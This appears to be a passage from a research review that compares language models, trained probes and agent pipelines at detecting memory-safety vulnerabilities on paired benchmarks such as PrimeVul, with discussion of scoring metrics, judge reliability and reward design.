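- **Flaw type.** The model learned to call nearly every function safe, because that is much easier than naming the right type. Nie and colleagues had seen the same drift in VulnLLM-R.
- **Root cause, as judged by GPT-OSS-120B.** The score improved, and training was stable.
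- **A checklist for each function.** This worked somewhat better still, but a language model has to write a separate checklist for every function.

For `set_name`, the checklist might cover whether the answer reports an out-of-bounds write, points to the `memcpy` line and explains that `len` can exceed the buffer size. The reward is 0.4 × type + 0.2 × location + 0.4 × reasoning. The type score is 1 or −1, and the location and reasoning scores are each 0, 0.5 or 1. Li and colleagues attribute the final model's 21.08% to this reward.

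MARCO, an earlier method, uses GRPO and rewards only the verdict. It improved on the untrained model but did worse than training a model only to imitate good analyses. The reward therefore mattered at least as much as the algorithm.

The imitation stage comes first because GRPO needs some correct attempts to learn from. Reinforcement learning worked much worse without this stage, but going through the imitation data five times instead of three lowered the final one-try score by 9%, because the model's attempts had become less varied. When Li and colleagues left out the pairs that the model always or never got right at the start, the score fell from 18.8% to 16.0%, presumably because some pairs it never got right at first became solvable later.

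### How reliable the judge is

All of these scores depend on the judge. Li and colleagues checked 400 judgments of Qwen3-4B's answers by hand and found one error by GPT-OSS-120B, five by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B and 59 by GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini mostly erred by accepting answers that named a similar flaw type but gave the wrong reason.

The judge's error rate of 0.25% is impressive, but the check was fairly easy because Qwen3-4B named the true cause in only about 9% of the vulnerable functions. A judge that rejected everything would have made roughly 35 errors. The check also covered only vulnerable functions. Fixed ones are probably harder to judge, because the judge has to distinguish the old flaw from similar ones.

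The OpenVul model is unlikely to have overfitted to its judge, GPT-OSS-120B, even though the judge also supplied the rewards during training. When Li and colleagues rescored the model's answers with Qwen3.5-122B, the one-try score was 20.89% instead of 21.08%, and the two judges mostly agreed on individual answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Other groups have found somewhat higher error rates. In *Beyond True or False*, GPT-5 was wrong in 9% of the cases where it rejected an explanation and 1.5% of those where it accepted one. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings and wrongly rejected the other two. If OpenVul's judge also errs toward rejection, the true scores are a little higher than reported.

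### Stronger models stand out more

Li and colleagues' ranking is very different from the one in Cichoń and Dmitruk's plain paired test. In the paired test, the smaller Qwen3-4B got 18% of pairs right and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 8%, and Qwen3-4B also had the higher net score. In OpenVul, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 22.5% right and Qwen3-4B got 7.45%. Cichoń and Dmitruk point out that large models lead small ones by 10 to 15 points only where a judge reads the explanation.

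The comparison is imperfect because the DeepSeek versions and test functions differ, and because only OpenVul supplied context, which a large model may make better use of. *Beyond True or False* gives more reliable evidence because it scores the same answers both with and without considering the explanation. It uses a scoring rule close to OpenVul's and tests ten models, from GPT-3.5 to xAI's Grok-4, on 114 vulnerabilities and their fixes, with surrounding code included.

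With the simpler of the two prompts, Llama 3.1 8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable functions but named the true cause in fewer than 10%. Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 of 60% to 65% for the verdict and 29% to 50% for the explanation. Flagging every function would give an F1 of 67% for the verdict on these data and zero for the explanation, so the strongest models look better than this baseline only when their explanations are scored.

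Strong models also reach correct verdicts with wrong reasoning. Such cases made up 30.3% of the correct verdicts across all ten models, and about the same share for Grok-4 with the simpler prompt. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function but attributed the flaw to a harmless `sprintf` call. It described the `strncpy` call that contained the actual flaw as good practice, so a developer who followed the report would have repaired the wrong line.

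### A small trained model beside much larger ones

The OpenVul model's one-try score is 1.4 points below DeepSeek-V3.1's. The margin of error on that difference is at most about 3.6 points if the pairs are independent, so the two scores are not clearly different. The OpenVul model also comes within half a point of DeepSeek-R1-0528, the teacher model whose analyses it was trained to imitate.

On the net score, however, DeepSeek-V3.1 leads by 4.6 points, slightly more than the margin of error of about 4.1. Both models identified the true cause in 26% of the vulnerable functions, but the OpenVul model still reported the old flaw in 10% of the fixed versions, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

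The OpenVul model has the best eight-try score in the comparison, 47% against 42%. It solved more pairs at least once, but it was right in about 45% of its attempts on those pairs, compared with about 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The higher eight-try score would help a user only if something else, such as a test that triggers the crash, could pick out the right answer.

Models trained in two other papers show a similar pattern. The four-billion-parameter model in *VULPO* reached 22.6% on one try and 53.9% on eight, again about level with DeepSeek-V3.1 on one try. *Beyond True or False* trained eight-billion-parameter models and compared them with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 114 functions. When the prompt named the flaw type to look for, the best of them had an explanation F1 of 78.9%, compared with 76.1% for Claude's best result. Their accuracy differed by about four functions. Without that hint, Claude's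 best result led 74.6% to 71.0%.

All the large models in this comparison date from 2025, so the results don't show whether a trained four-billion-parameter model could match the general-purpose models of 2026.

Training also left the model flagging almost every function, a fault that OpenVul's own scoring does not show. Cichoń and Dmitruk ran the released OpenVul model on their plain paired test, where it flagged 96% of all functions and got only 4.4% of pairs right. Its net score was 3.2 points, a third of the untrained Qwen3-4B's 9.6. The missing context may explain some of this, but the reward probably explains more. The reward did not penalize the model for reporting an unrelated flaw in a fixed function, and each extra flaw the model listed in a vulnerable function gave it another chance to name the true cause.

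Training in OpenVul tripled how often the model named the true cause but only doubled how often it reported the old flaw after the fix. Longer lists of guesses would have raised both rates by about the same factor, so they can't explain all of the model's progress. The model did learn something about vulnerabilities, but its verdict alone became almost useless.

CodeBERT and similar detectors produce only a verdict, with no explanation for a judge to score. OpenVul can therefore use explanation scores to compare general models with specialised reasoning models, but any comparison that includes the older fine-tuned detectors must rely on verdicts alone.

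## Seven models from DeepSeek-R1 to Claude Opus 4.8 under one protocol

Pair-correct scores from different papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own prompt, method of extracting answers and limit on answer length. In September 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk measured how much these choices matter. They gave the same prompt to seven models on six sets of pairs, and to 61 smaller open models on one of those sets. On PrimeVul, Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% of the pairs right, while Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, got 17%.

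### One request, six sets of pairs

The model is given the role of security analyst and the function, with no code from elsewhere in the program, and must decide whether the function contains a memory-safety or security vulnerability. After the verdict line, it must name the type of bug, the rule the code breaks and the path that leads to the violation, or explain why the function is safe.

Each model judged every function three times at temperature 0.7, where answers can vary, and the majority verdict counted. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long. In a trial on 40 pairs, removing this limit made no difference for the seven main models.

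Cichoń and Dmitruk drew 200 pairs each from PrimeVul, VulnPatchPairs, JitVul and PairVul, which covers the Linux kernel. These four sets consist of functions from before and after real security commits. The fifth set, SecLLMHolmes, has 33 hand-picked pairs, some of them artificial. For the sixth, Cichoń and Dmitruk pooled 5,705 pairs from PrimeVul, ARVO and other CVE fixes, and drew 1,000. Half of the 1,000 contain a flaw that someone has reproduced by running the code, so their labels are more reliable than labels based on the commit alone. The sets are not fully independent, because 423 of the 1,000 pairs come from PrimeVul.

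The table gives pair-correct in percent, with the net score in brackets. The margin of error for pair-correct is about 5 points on 200 pairs and 2.5 points on the pooled set.

| | PrimeVul | VulnPatchPairs | PairVul | JitVul | SecLLMHolmes | Pooled set | Mean net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 (5) | 13 (10) | 19 (15) | 12 (8) | 15 (15) | 18 (16) | 11.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 18 (14) | 15 (9) | 18 (11) | 17 (13) | 9 (0) | 25 (22) | 11.4 |
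| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 (14) | 12 (2) | 18 (8) | 15 (10) | 12 (9) | 17 (13) | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 (6) | 13 (4) | 14 (2) | 23 (17) | 24 (15) | 21 (9) | 9.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 (7) | 8 (2) | 12 (5) | 9 (7) | 6 (3) | 11 (9) | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7 (5) | 12 (5) | 6 (6) | 10 (4) | 9 (3) | 10 (7) | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 (−3) | 9 (1) | 15 (7) | 11 (7) | 12 (9) | 8 (3) | 3.8 |

Qwen3-8B has a higher pair-correct score than Opus 4.8 on four sets and ties with it on a fifth, but it also reverses many more pairs. Of the 1,000 pooled pairs, Qwen3-8B got 207 right and reversed 112, while Opus got 177 right and reversed 19. When a model gave the two functions in a pair different labels, Opus was right 90% of the time and Qwen3-8B 65%.

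By net score, Opus therefore leads on three sets, ties with Qwen3-8B on SecLLMHolmes, and trails it on PrimeVul and JitVul. Opus's six-point lead on the pooled set exceeds the margin of error of about four points. On PrimeVul, the one-point gap is within the margin of about nine, so the result doesn't show which model is better.

Most of the other differences could also be due to chance. Cichoń and Dmitruk compared models next to each other in the pair-correct ranking of each set, and only three of the 36 gaps were larger than chance could explain. The later models don't do better as a group either. DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, has a higher average net score than GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek-V3.2, both released in the second half of that year.

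### Why F1 follows the flag rate

The models rank quite differently when the same answers are scored by F1. The next table shows the results on the pooled set and adds DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which Cichoń and Dmitruk ran on all 5,705 pairs on their own hardware.

| Pooled set (%) | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Right when the answers differ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82 | 2 | 1 | 89 | 68 |
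| GPT-5.2 | 82 | 5 | 2 | 85 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53 | 18 | 4 | 87 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67 | 10 | 5 | 79 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53 | 27 | 2 | 90 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67 | 19 | 6 | 59 | 61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44 | 24 | 11 | 65 | 59 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 41 | 45 | 3 | 75 | 52 |
| Flagging everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | | 67 |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 have the same F1, although Grok got more than twice as many pairs right. Across the 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 has a rank correlation of +0.86 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.92) with the share of pairs in which the model flags both versions, but only +0.16 (−0.16 to 0.46) with pair-correct. On each of the six benchmarks, different models had the highest F1 and the highest pair-correct.

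This follows from the arithmetic of a paired test. Let f be a model's flag rate and s its net score. Recall and the false positive rate average to f and differ by s, so recall is f + s/2. With n pairs, the model flags 2fn functions, n(f + s/2) of them correctly, and n functions are vulnerable. F1 is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of all flags and all vulnerable functions:

F1 = (2f + s) / (2f + 1).

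Across all 68 models, net scores range from −3 to 22 points and flag rates from 3% to 100%. Going from the lowest net score to the highest raises F1 by about 11 points at a flag rate of 60%, while going from the lowest flag rate to the highest raises it by about 61 points at a net score of zero. If Qwen3-Coder kept its net score but flagged 88% of functions, as GPT-5.2 does, its F1 would rise from 52% to 66%.

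### Models whose answers ignore the fix

The 61 open models have between 1.5 and 36 billion parameters and ran on the 1,000 pooled pairs. Their net score is above zero for 23 models, below zero for one, and can't be distinguished from zero for the other 37. All seven main models score above zero on this set.

Of the 68 models, 64 gave the two versions of a function the same answer more often than they would if they judged each version independently, so a score near zero doesn't mean that a model answers at random. Opus 4.8, for example, flags 63% of functions. If its answers were independent, it would flag both versions in 40% of pairs and clear both in 14%, but it actually flags both in 53% and clears both in 27%. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the verdict depends mainly on the text that the two versions share. For example, a model might flag a long parser full of pointer arithmetic whether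 or not it includes the check that fixes the vulnerability.

Model size explains little of this. The two best open models, Qwen3.6-27B and a modified copy of it, have net scores of 20.5 and 21.9 points, about the same as Grok 4.3's 21.7. Refusal training doesn't seem to lower the scores either. The modified copy is one of eight "abliterated" copies, from which hobbyists have removed the internal signal that makes a model refuse requests. Seven of the eight scored within 3.5 points of the original.

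Reasoning seems to help. Fifteen open models have a net score above 5 points, and all but one write out their reasoning before they answer. However, eleven of the fifteen are Qwen models, so the advantage could come from something else about that family. Four other families allow a closer comparison because the test includes both a reasoning and a non-reasoning version of each. The reasoning version scored higher in all four, by 1 to 5.8 points, but only the largest gap, for the Olmo models, clearly exceeds the margin of error.

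*Trusting the Tool* found no such advantage for newer DeepSeek models on 187 shorter PrimeVul pairs. The non-reasoning model flagged 36% of all functions and 45% of the vulnerable ones. A DeepSeek model with reasoning switched on flagged 69% of all functions and 78% of the vulnerable ones. Both results imply a net score of about 18 points. Reasoning made the model flag more of both the vulnerable and fixed versions, but it was no better at telling them apart. That model ran at the lowest reasoning setting, which may have limited the benefit.

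Extra training on security didn't raise the scores. The seven security-tuned models, including the specialised reasoning models VulnLLM-R and OpenVul, had net scores between −3 and 5 points and flag rates from 17% to 100%. Another of the seven, WhiteRabbitNeo, scored 5.5 points below a general model in the test from the same Qwen2.5-Coder line.

*MiST* (2026) had more success by adding a stage of general cybersecurity training before any training on PrimeVul. Its models beat the corresponding Qwen models on PrimeVul's pairs even before training on that task. But *MiST* reports only the pair-correct score, which a model can also raise by flagging closer to half of the functions as vulnerable.

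### How to read the verdict and how long to let the model write

Cichoń and Dmitruk normally used a simple program to extract the verdict line from each answer. To test this method, they had three language models judge what the analysis concluded in every answer on the pooled set. Using the judges' verdicts changed pair-correct by a tenth of a point for the typical model.

For a few models, the score changed a lot when a judge read the answers instead of a program. The abliterated copy of gpt-oss-20b writes "vulnerable" on the verdict line for almost every function, but often reaches the opposite conclusion in its analysis. Its pair-correct is 0.6% by the verdict line and 16% to 18% by the judges' readings. VulnLLM-R often answers in the format it was trained to use, which the program can't read, and its score rises from 7% to 12% with a judge.

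The judge models also make errors. GPT-OSS-120B, which also scored the explanations in OpenVul, lowered GPT-5.2's score from 11% to 6%, mostly by recording "not vulnerable" verdicts as "vulnerable". Grok 4.3, as judge, labeled all 86 empty answers "not vulnerable".

The limit on answer length had a small measured effect on GPT-5.2's accuracy. At 1,024 tokens, the limit in the 2024 PrimeVul experiments, the model gave no verdict in 19% of its answers. On the 90 pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk ran at both limits, it got 6.7% right with 1,024 tokens and 8.9% with 32,768. The interval around this 2.2-point difference runs from −2.2 to 6.7, so a moderate effect is still possible. DeepSeek-R1 needs a higher limit and still gave no verdict in 11% of its answers at 4,096 tokens.

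By comparison, pair-correct varies by up to 18 points between models on the same set, and by up to 16 points between sets for the same model. Cichoń and Dmitruk also list the metric as a protocol effect, because F1 was 29 to 59 points higher than pair-correct on the same answers. That gap means little by itself, since the two scores have different scales. The change in the models' ranking is better evidence that the metric matters.

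### The prompt

Cichoń and Dmitruk worded the request the same way throughout, which they name as a limitation. The wording may matter more than anything they varied. *MetaVul* (Ceka, Garg and colleagues, 2026) had one AI agent rewrite the instructions for another. The first agent read the second's mistakes on 202 pairs from other datasets and proposed new instructions, up to 15 times. The second agent had no tools and saw one function at a time. Ceka and colleagues then tested the resulting instructions on 430 PrimeVul pairs.

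Instructions developed with Claude Opus 4.6 raised that model's pair-correct by 8.4 points. The same instructions raised Claude Opus 5's by 14.7 points, although that model was not used to develop them. Ceka and colleagues describe this as a 1.7-fold improvement, which implies a rise from about 21% to about 36%. Instructions developed with DeepSeek V4 Flash raised its pair-correct by 25.8 points, from about 14% to 39%. The gain for Opus 5 is about as large as the whole spread between the seven models, and the gain for DeepSeek V4 Flash is larger.

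Part of such a gain could come from the models flagging fewer functions, which can raise pair-correct on its own. During development, the best instructions cut the number of flagged functions by 31% to 49%.

Ceka and colleagues give GPT-4o's recall and false positive rate, which makes it possible to check whether a change of instructions improved its judgement or only its flag rate. With the original instructions, GPT-4o got 71 of the 430 pairs right and reversed 56. With instructions developed for DeepSeek, it got 100 right and reversed 59. Its net score therefore rose from 3.5 to 9.5 points, so the new instructions seem to have improved its judgement as well as its flag rate. However, the margin of error on this six-point gain is nearly eight points, and the new instructions were the most accurate of several sets that Ceka and colleagues tried on the same pairs.

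If a prompt can add 15 points, the table shows how well the seven models perform with one particular prompt, and a different prompt could change their order.

### What a probe finds in the activations

A low score might mean that the function's text doesn't contain enough information to tell the two versions apart. Cichoń and Dmitruk looked for that information inside six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They averaged each layer's activations over the function and trained a probe to predict from these averages whether the function was vulnerable. Each test used functions from projects that were absent from the probe's training data. The score is the share of pairs ranked correctly, as in PairRank.

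The probe ranked 81% to 82% of pairs correctly. The models' own verdicts, scored the same way, ranked 50% to 57% correctly. Asking for a bare "yes" or "no" and comparing the probabilities of the two words gave 45% to 55%. An "activation oracle", an add-on trained to answer questions about a model's activations, was also near chance, at 43% to 52%.

Much of the probe's success could come from differences in code length. Fixes usually add code, and the fixed version is longer in 87.5% of the pooled pairs, so a rule that calls the shorter version vulnerable beats the probe without reading the code. Cichoń and Dmitruk repeated the test on the 564 pairs whose versions differ in length by less than 5%, this time with 67 models. The median probe still ranked 78% of these pairs correctly, compared with 64% for a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

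On the 125 pairs where the fix made the function shorter, the probe's median score was 55%, close to chance. It had apparently learned to recognise the kind of code that fixes add, such as the new `if` line with its early return in the repaired `set_name`. A probe could rank this version as safer without detecting that `len` might exceed the buffer size, and it would probably do the same if the check contained the faulty `>`.

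The experiment shows that the activations carry a clue that the verdicts don't reflect. It doesn't show that the models could use this clue, because Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't alter the activations to see whether the verdicts would change. They also didn't train a probe only on pairs of equal length, or on a network with random parameters, which would show how much of the result depends on what the model has learned. Ranking two versions of a function is also easier than judging one function by itself. The next section covers a complete detector that Lbath and Amini built on the same principle.

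### Beside GPT-4's score of 2024

GPT-4 with chain of thought got 12.94% of PrimeVul's pairs right in 2024. Two years later, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B did better on this set, at 17% to 18%, while the other four of the seven models did worse, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The net scores suggest slightly more progress. Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-R1 both score 14 points, compared with 4.6 for GPT-4, and that lead of more than nine points is larger than the margin of error of about seven. The other five models score between −3 and 7 points, and none is clearly better than GPT-4.

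These figures don't make a trend line, because nearly everything else about the tests differs too:

- Ding and colleagues used their own prompt and took a single answer at temperature zero. Cichoń and Dmitruk took the majority of three answers at temperature 0.7.
- GPT-4 could write at most 1,024 tokens, while the newer models had 32 times as many.
- GPT-4 judged all 564 pairs of the original release. The newer models judged 200 of the 435 pairs that remained after the dataset shrank.
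- With 200 pairs, a pair-correct rate of 13% could easily be 8% or 18%, which covers almost the whole range of the seven models.

Four of the five released sets are also older than every model tested, so the models may have seen the functions and their fixes in training. Such exposure would tend to raise the newer models' scores, so an unfair test is a less likely explanation for the lack of clear progress.

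None of the 68 models is a fine-tuned detector like CodeBERT, so the study doesn't directly test whether general models now outperform such detectors. The five detectors that Ding and colleagues fine-tuned had net scores of 1.1 points or less on the original pairs. Most of the seven newer models score higher on PrimeVul, but the comparison has the weaknesses just listed, and it leaves out the realistic mix of mostly benign functions on which fine-tuned detectors do best.

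### Models newer than Opus 4.8

The seven models were no longer the latest when the study appeared. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) dates the release of Claude Opus 5 to July 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to September, and the first Gemini 4 model to October. As of early December, published function-level results exist for GPT-5.5, Opus 5 (in *MetaVul*) and Opus 5.5, but there seem to be none for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

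Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection*, tested GPT-5.5 and three other prompted models on 526 PrimeVul functions, about half of them vulnerable. The benign functions are a random sample, not paired with the vulnerable ones. The study also includes detectors trained on only 1,000 functions. The simpler of the two in the table adds a small trained classifier to a seven-billion-parameter language model whose own parameters stay fixed. The other, VulnLens, also takes as input seven descriptions of the function written by GPT-5.4, which cover matters such as memory access and data flow but contain no verdict.

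| 526 functions (%) | Recall | False positive rate | Recall minus false positive rate | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 8.5 | 37 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.8 | 17.3 | 37 | 63.0 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.1 | 28.5 | 43 | 71.5 | 71.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1 | 60.0 | 35 | 75.0 | 67.9 |
| Trained, code only | 73.7 | about 38 | about 36 | 69.9 | 67.9 |
| VulnLens | 82.3 | 31.5 | 51 | 77.2 | 75.5 |
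| Flagging everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 67.2 | 50.6 |

F1 is misleading here as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest F1 of the prompted models because it flags the most functions, but it has the smallest gap between recall and false positive rate. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 have a lower F1 than a program that flags every function, but they separate vulnerable from benign functions about as well as Gemini does.

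The prompted models and the simpler trained detector were within about three points of each other in accuracy, so a classifier trained on 1,000 functions roughly matched GPT-5.5. VulnLens did best, but its four-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro is within the margin of error of about five points. The descriptions helped only when combined with training. When Trad and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 its own descriptions and asked for a verdict, its accuracy fell by three points.

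GPT-5.5's recall exceeds its false positive rate by 37 points, far more than any net score in Cichoń and Dmitruk's tests. Much of this probably comes from using ordinary benign functions instead of repaired ones, as in the 2025 tests.

The best result on PrimeVul's pairs comes from Opus 5.5, which Pinzger and colleagues gave search tools and the project's source code so that it could look beyond the function. One agent proposed dangerous statements, a second checked each one, and a function counted as vulnerable if the second confirmed at least one. Opus 5.5 got 84 of 200 pairs right and reversed five, a net score of 39.5 points with a margin of error of about seven. In 73 of the 84 pairs, it had also confirmed an exploitable statement for an acceptable reason.

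Opus 4.8 had a net score of 5 points on PrimeVul, but it was given only the function and a short request, so the gap between it and Opus 5.5 can't be attributed entirely to the newer model. In the same set-up as Opus 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 23 points, Sonnet 5.5 scored 21.5 and Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, scored 18.5. Neither the set-up nor heavy tool use is therefore enough to produce a score near 40. DeepSeek made almost 60 tool calls per function, while Opus 5.5 at a lower reasoning setting made about seven and still scored 36.5 points.

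Nearly all of Opus 5.5's remaining errors were false alarms on repaired code. It flagged both the vulnerable and the repaired version in 103 pairs, and neither version in eight.

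## Trained probes and multi-step pipelines built on newer models

Claude Opus 5.5 got 42% of PrimeVul's pairs right without training on the dataset. A trained probe might do better, but outside researchers can test that only on open models. Lbath and Amini trained their probe, REVA, on three open models: Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. They also ran two multi-step pipelines, which need no training, on the same models. The probe was 59% to 60% accurate on the paired test, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were close to chance.

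### How the probe reads a function

REVA processes a function in four steps.

1. It builds a prompt from the function and facts about its surroundings. AI agents write a threat model once for each project, which describes the inputs an attacker controls and the role of the function's module. The prompt also includes warnings from the static scanner Semgrep, the places where the program calls the function, and types, macros and neighbouring functions from the same file.
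2. The language model reads this prompt once and writes nothing. The pass stops after the deepest of four chosen layers, which lie between 38% and 85% of the way through the network.
3. REVA keeps the activations at those four layers for the function's own tokens and discards the rest.
4. A small classifier called an attention probe gives each token a weight, combines the activations according to those weights, and converts the result into a risk score.

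For `set_name`, the prompt might include a note that names arrive over the network and a call that passes an unchecked `len`. The typical prompt has 3,840 tokens, of which only 601 are the function.

Lbath and Amini trained the 0.57-million-parameter probe on PrimeVul's training functions. The training objective penalises wrong classifications and also penalises ranking a fixed function above its vulnerable version. The probe uses these pairs only during training, and at test time it scores each function separately.

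The probe's accuracy on the 435 test pairs was 58.9% with Muse-Glimmer, 59.5% with Qwen and 60.0% with GLM. It got both functions right in 20.2% to 22.3% of pairs and both wrong in 2.3% to 3.0%, so when its two verdicts differed, it was right about nine times out of ten. When Lbath and Amini gave the same prompt to the same models and asked for a yes or no, accuracy was 7.4 to 8.7 points lower.

Asking for only a yes or no is a weak form of prompting, though. When Pinzger and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B search tools and source code and let it analyze at length, its net score was 18.5 points. The probe trained on the same model scored about the same, 19.1, with less than a second of computing per function.

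### What the 60% depends on

The extra context contributed little. On the validation set, removing the information from the project lowered accuracy by 1.0 point and keeping only the function lowered it by 1.9 points, but neither change was statistically significant. Replacing the attention weights with a plain average over all tokens lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, which suggests that the useful signal is in a small part of each function.

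The age of the code mattered more. In cross-validation, where Lbath and Amini repeatedly trained on four fifths of the training set and tested on the rest, the probe on GLM reached 66.2%, 6 points above its result on the test set. Keeping each project's functions in the same fifth lowered the cross-validation score by only 1.3 to 2.7 points, so unfamiliar projects don't explain most of the drop. Lbath and Amini attribute it to the test set's newer code. Users would also apply the probe to code newer than its training data, so the test-set result of 60% is more realistic.

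Even that may be slightly high. For all three models, the accuracy and false positive rate add up to exactly 100%, which happens only if the probe flags half of the functions. A threshold chosen on older data would be unlikely to produce this result three times. Lbath and Amini don't explain how they set the threshold, but they probably used the median score of the test functions. That works here because half of the test functions are vulnerable, but a user with new code wouldn't know the proportion and would have to choose a threshold some other way.

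It is also unclear what the probe has learned. Lbath and Amini argue that its low reversed rate suggests it detects the vulnerability itself, since surface features shared by both versions of a function can't separate them. But the probe could instead have learned to recognise features that fixes tend to add, as Cichoń and Dmitruk's probe apparently had. Pairs where the fix shortened the function exposed this in the earlier probe, and Lbath and Amini don't report how REVA does on such pairs. Attention weights would also outperform a plain average if the probe put most of its weight on a new `if` line with an early return.

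### Three pipelines on GPT-4o

Multi-step pipelines call a model several times with different instructions, without further training. Three have published results with GPT-4o on the 435 pairs. With a single chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4o labeled both functions correctly in 40 pairs and swapped the labels in 29, for a net score of 2.5 percentage points.

*Let the Trial Begin* (Widyasari, Ang et al., 2025) presents VulTrial, a mock trial. One copy of the model lists possible flaws, a second defends the code as its author, a third, the moderator, summarises both sides, and a fourth acts as the jury. VulTrial flags a function only if the jury finds a flaw that is valid, severe and needs immediate repair. It got 81 pairs right and reversed 50. Widyasari and colleagues then fine-tuned one role at a time on 50 pairs, and tuning the moderator helped most. The number of correct pairs rose to 96 and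 the net score from 7.1 to 10.3 points, a gain well within the margin of error.

*VulAgent* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides the search among agents specializing in areas such as memory, permissions and concurrency. It turns each suspected vulnerability into a hypothesis that specifies the conditions that must hold and a path from the attacker's input to the dangerous operation. For `set_name`, the condition would be that `len` can be 64 or more. VulAgent searches the surrounding program for a check that rules this out, such as a limit in the calling function, and then looks for protection along the path. It got 26.6% of pairs right and reversed 10.1%.

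VulTriage prepares three texts before prompting the model to classify a function. The first describes the function's branches and data flows, which a program-analysis tool extracts and templates turn into sentences. For the second, the model predicts at most two flaw types, and VulTriage retrieves matching entries from the CWE catalogue. The third is the model's summary of what the function does. In *VulTriage*, this pipeline labelled both functions correctly in 147 pairs and reversed the labels in 29, for an accuracy of 63.6% and a net score of 27.1 points.

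Lbath and Amini could not reproduce the 63.6%, although they give no figure for their own attempt with GPT-4o. The results in *VulTriage* also look unstable. The paper tests the contribution of each text on 131 of the 435 pairs. The full pipeline got 42% of these right and reversed 2%. If these answers came from the main test, the pipeline got 30% of the other 304 pairs right and reversed 9%. A random sample would very rarely differ this much from the remaining pairs. If the answers came from a separate run, the pipeline's results may vary a lot between runs.

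### The same pipelines on newer models

Lbath and Amini ran the released code of VulTriage and VulAgent on the three models they had used for the probe. VulTriage's accuracy was 53.6% with Muse-Glimmer, 53.9% with Qwen and 59.2% with GLM. VulAgent scored between 52.2% and 54.5%, compared with 58.4% in the published GPT-4o result. All three models are about two years newer than GPT-4o, but they scored below its published results in both pipelines.

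Some of this may come from the way the reruns worked. Lbath and Amini counted a function as benign if a pipeline gave no verdict, usually because the model's reasoning exceeded the token limit. VulAgent generated an average of 185,000 tokens per function with GLM, so unfinished answers may have lowered its score. Instructions that worked well with GPT-4o may also work less well with the newer models.

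The probe was about 5 to 7 points more accurate than either pipeline on Muse-Glimmer and Qwen. On GLM it led VulTriage by only 0.8 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 3.8. VulTriage got more GLM pairs right than the probe (26.0% vs. 22.3%) but also reversed more (7.6% vs. 2.3%). The probe took about one second per function, while the pipelines took between 108 seconds and 94 minutes. Screening 1,000 functions cost about $1 with the probe, $9 to $61 with VulTriage, and $63 to $307 with VulAgent.

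Neither approach is accurate enough to use alone. If 56 of 1,000 functions were vulnerable, as in VulSpot, the probe on GLM would raise about 34 correct alarms and 378 false ones. Ordinary benign functions might trigger fewer false alarms than repaired ones do. Lbath and Amini intend the probe as a first filter that passes risky functions to a slower system.

### Debate, traced code and past vulnerabilities

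Other pipelines report higher scores or use different kinds of evidence. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonVul, which gives each function to three models. Phi-4 checks it against secure coding rules, Llama 4 compares it with a similar past vulnerability and its fix, and DeepSeek-V3 looks for ways to attack it. If the models disagree, ReasonVul gives each one the others' arguments and has it answer again, for up to two rounds. If they still disagree, the verdict is "benign". ReasonVul got 40.0% of the test pairs right. Its recall and false positive rate imply that it reversed only two pairs, for a net score of 39.5 points, the same as Opus 5.5 with tools.

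There are reasons to doubt this result. ReasonVul got only 30.4% of the validation pairs right, and Peng and colleagues used those pairs to choose the number of rounds. Scores normally stay level or fall on a later test set, as REVA's did, and a rise like ReasonVul's, of almost ten points, would rarely happen by chance.

Peng and colleagues' figures for the debate are also inconsistent. The three models initially disagreed on 542 functions, and the paper reports that a majority vote would have been right on 49 of these and the debate was right on 389. The figure for the vote is implausible because it means that reversing the majority's yes-or-no answers would make them right 91% of the time. The accuracies reported for the individual models imply that the majority was right on about 330 of the 542. If so, the debate was right on about 60 more functions than a vote would have been, not 340.

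Peng and colleagues also trained eight existing detectors on PrimeVul, including LineVul and MoEVD, both built on CodeBERT. The eight detectors got between 3.7% and 9.0% of pairs right, and the best net score was 7.4 points. Their result for VulTrial is less useful because, although they state that they reran every baseline, all six of their VulTrial scores match the published scores of the fine-tuned version to two decimal places. A new run would be very unlikely to match that closely.

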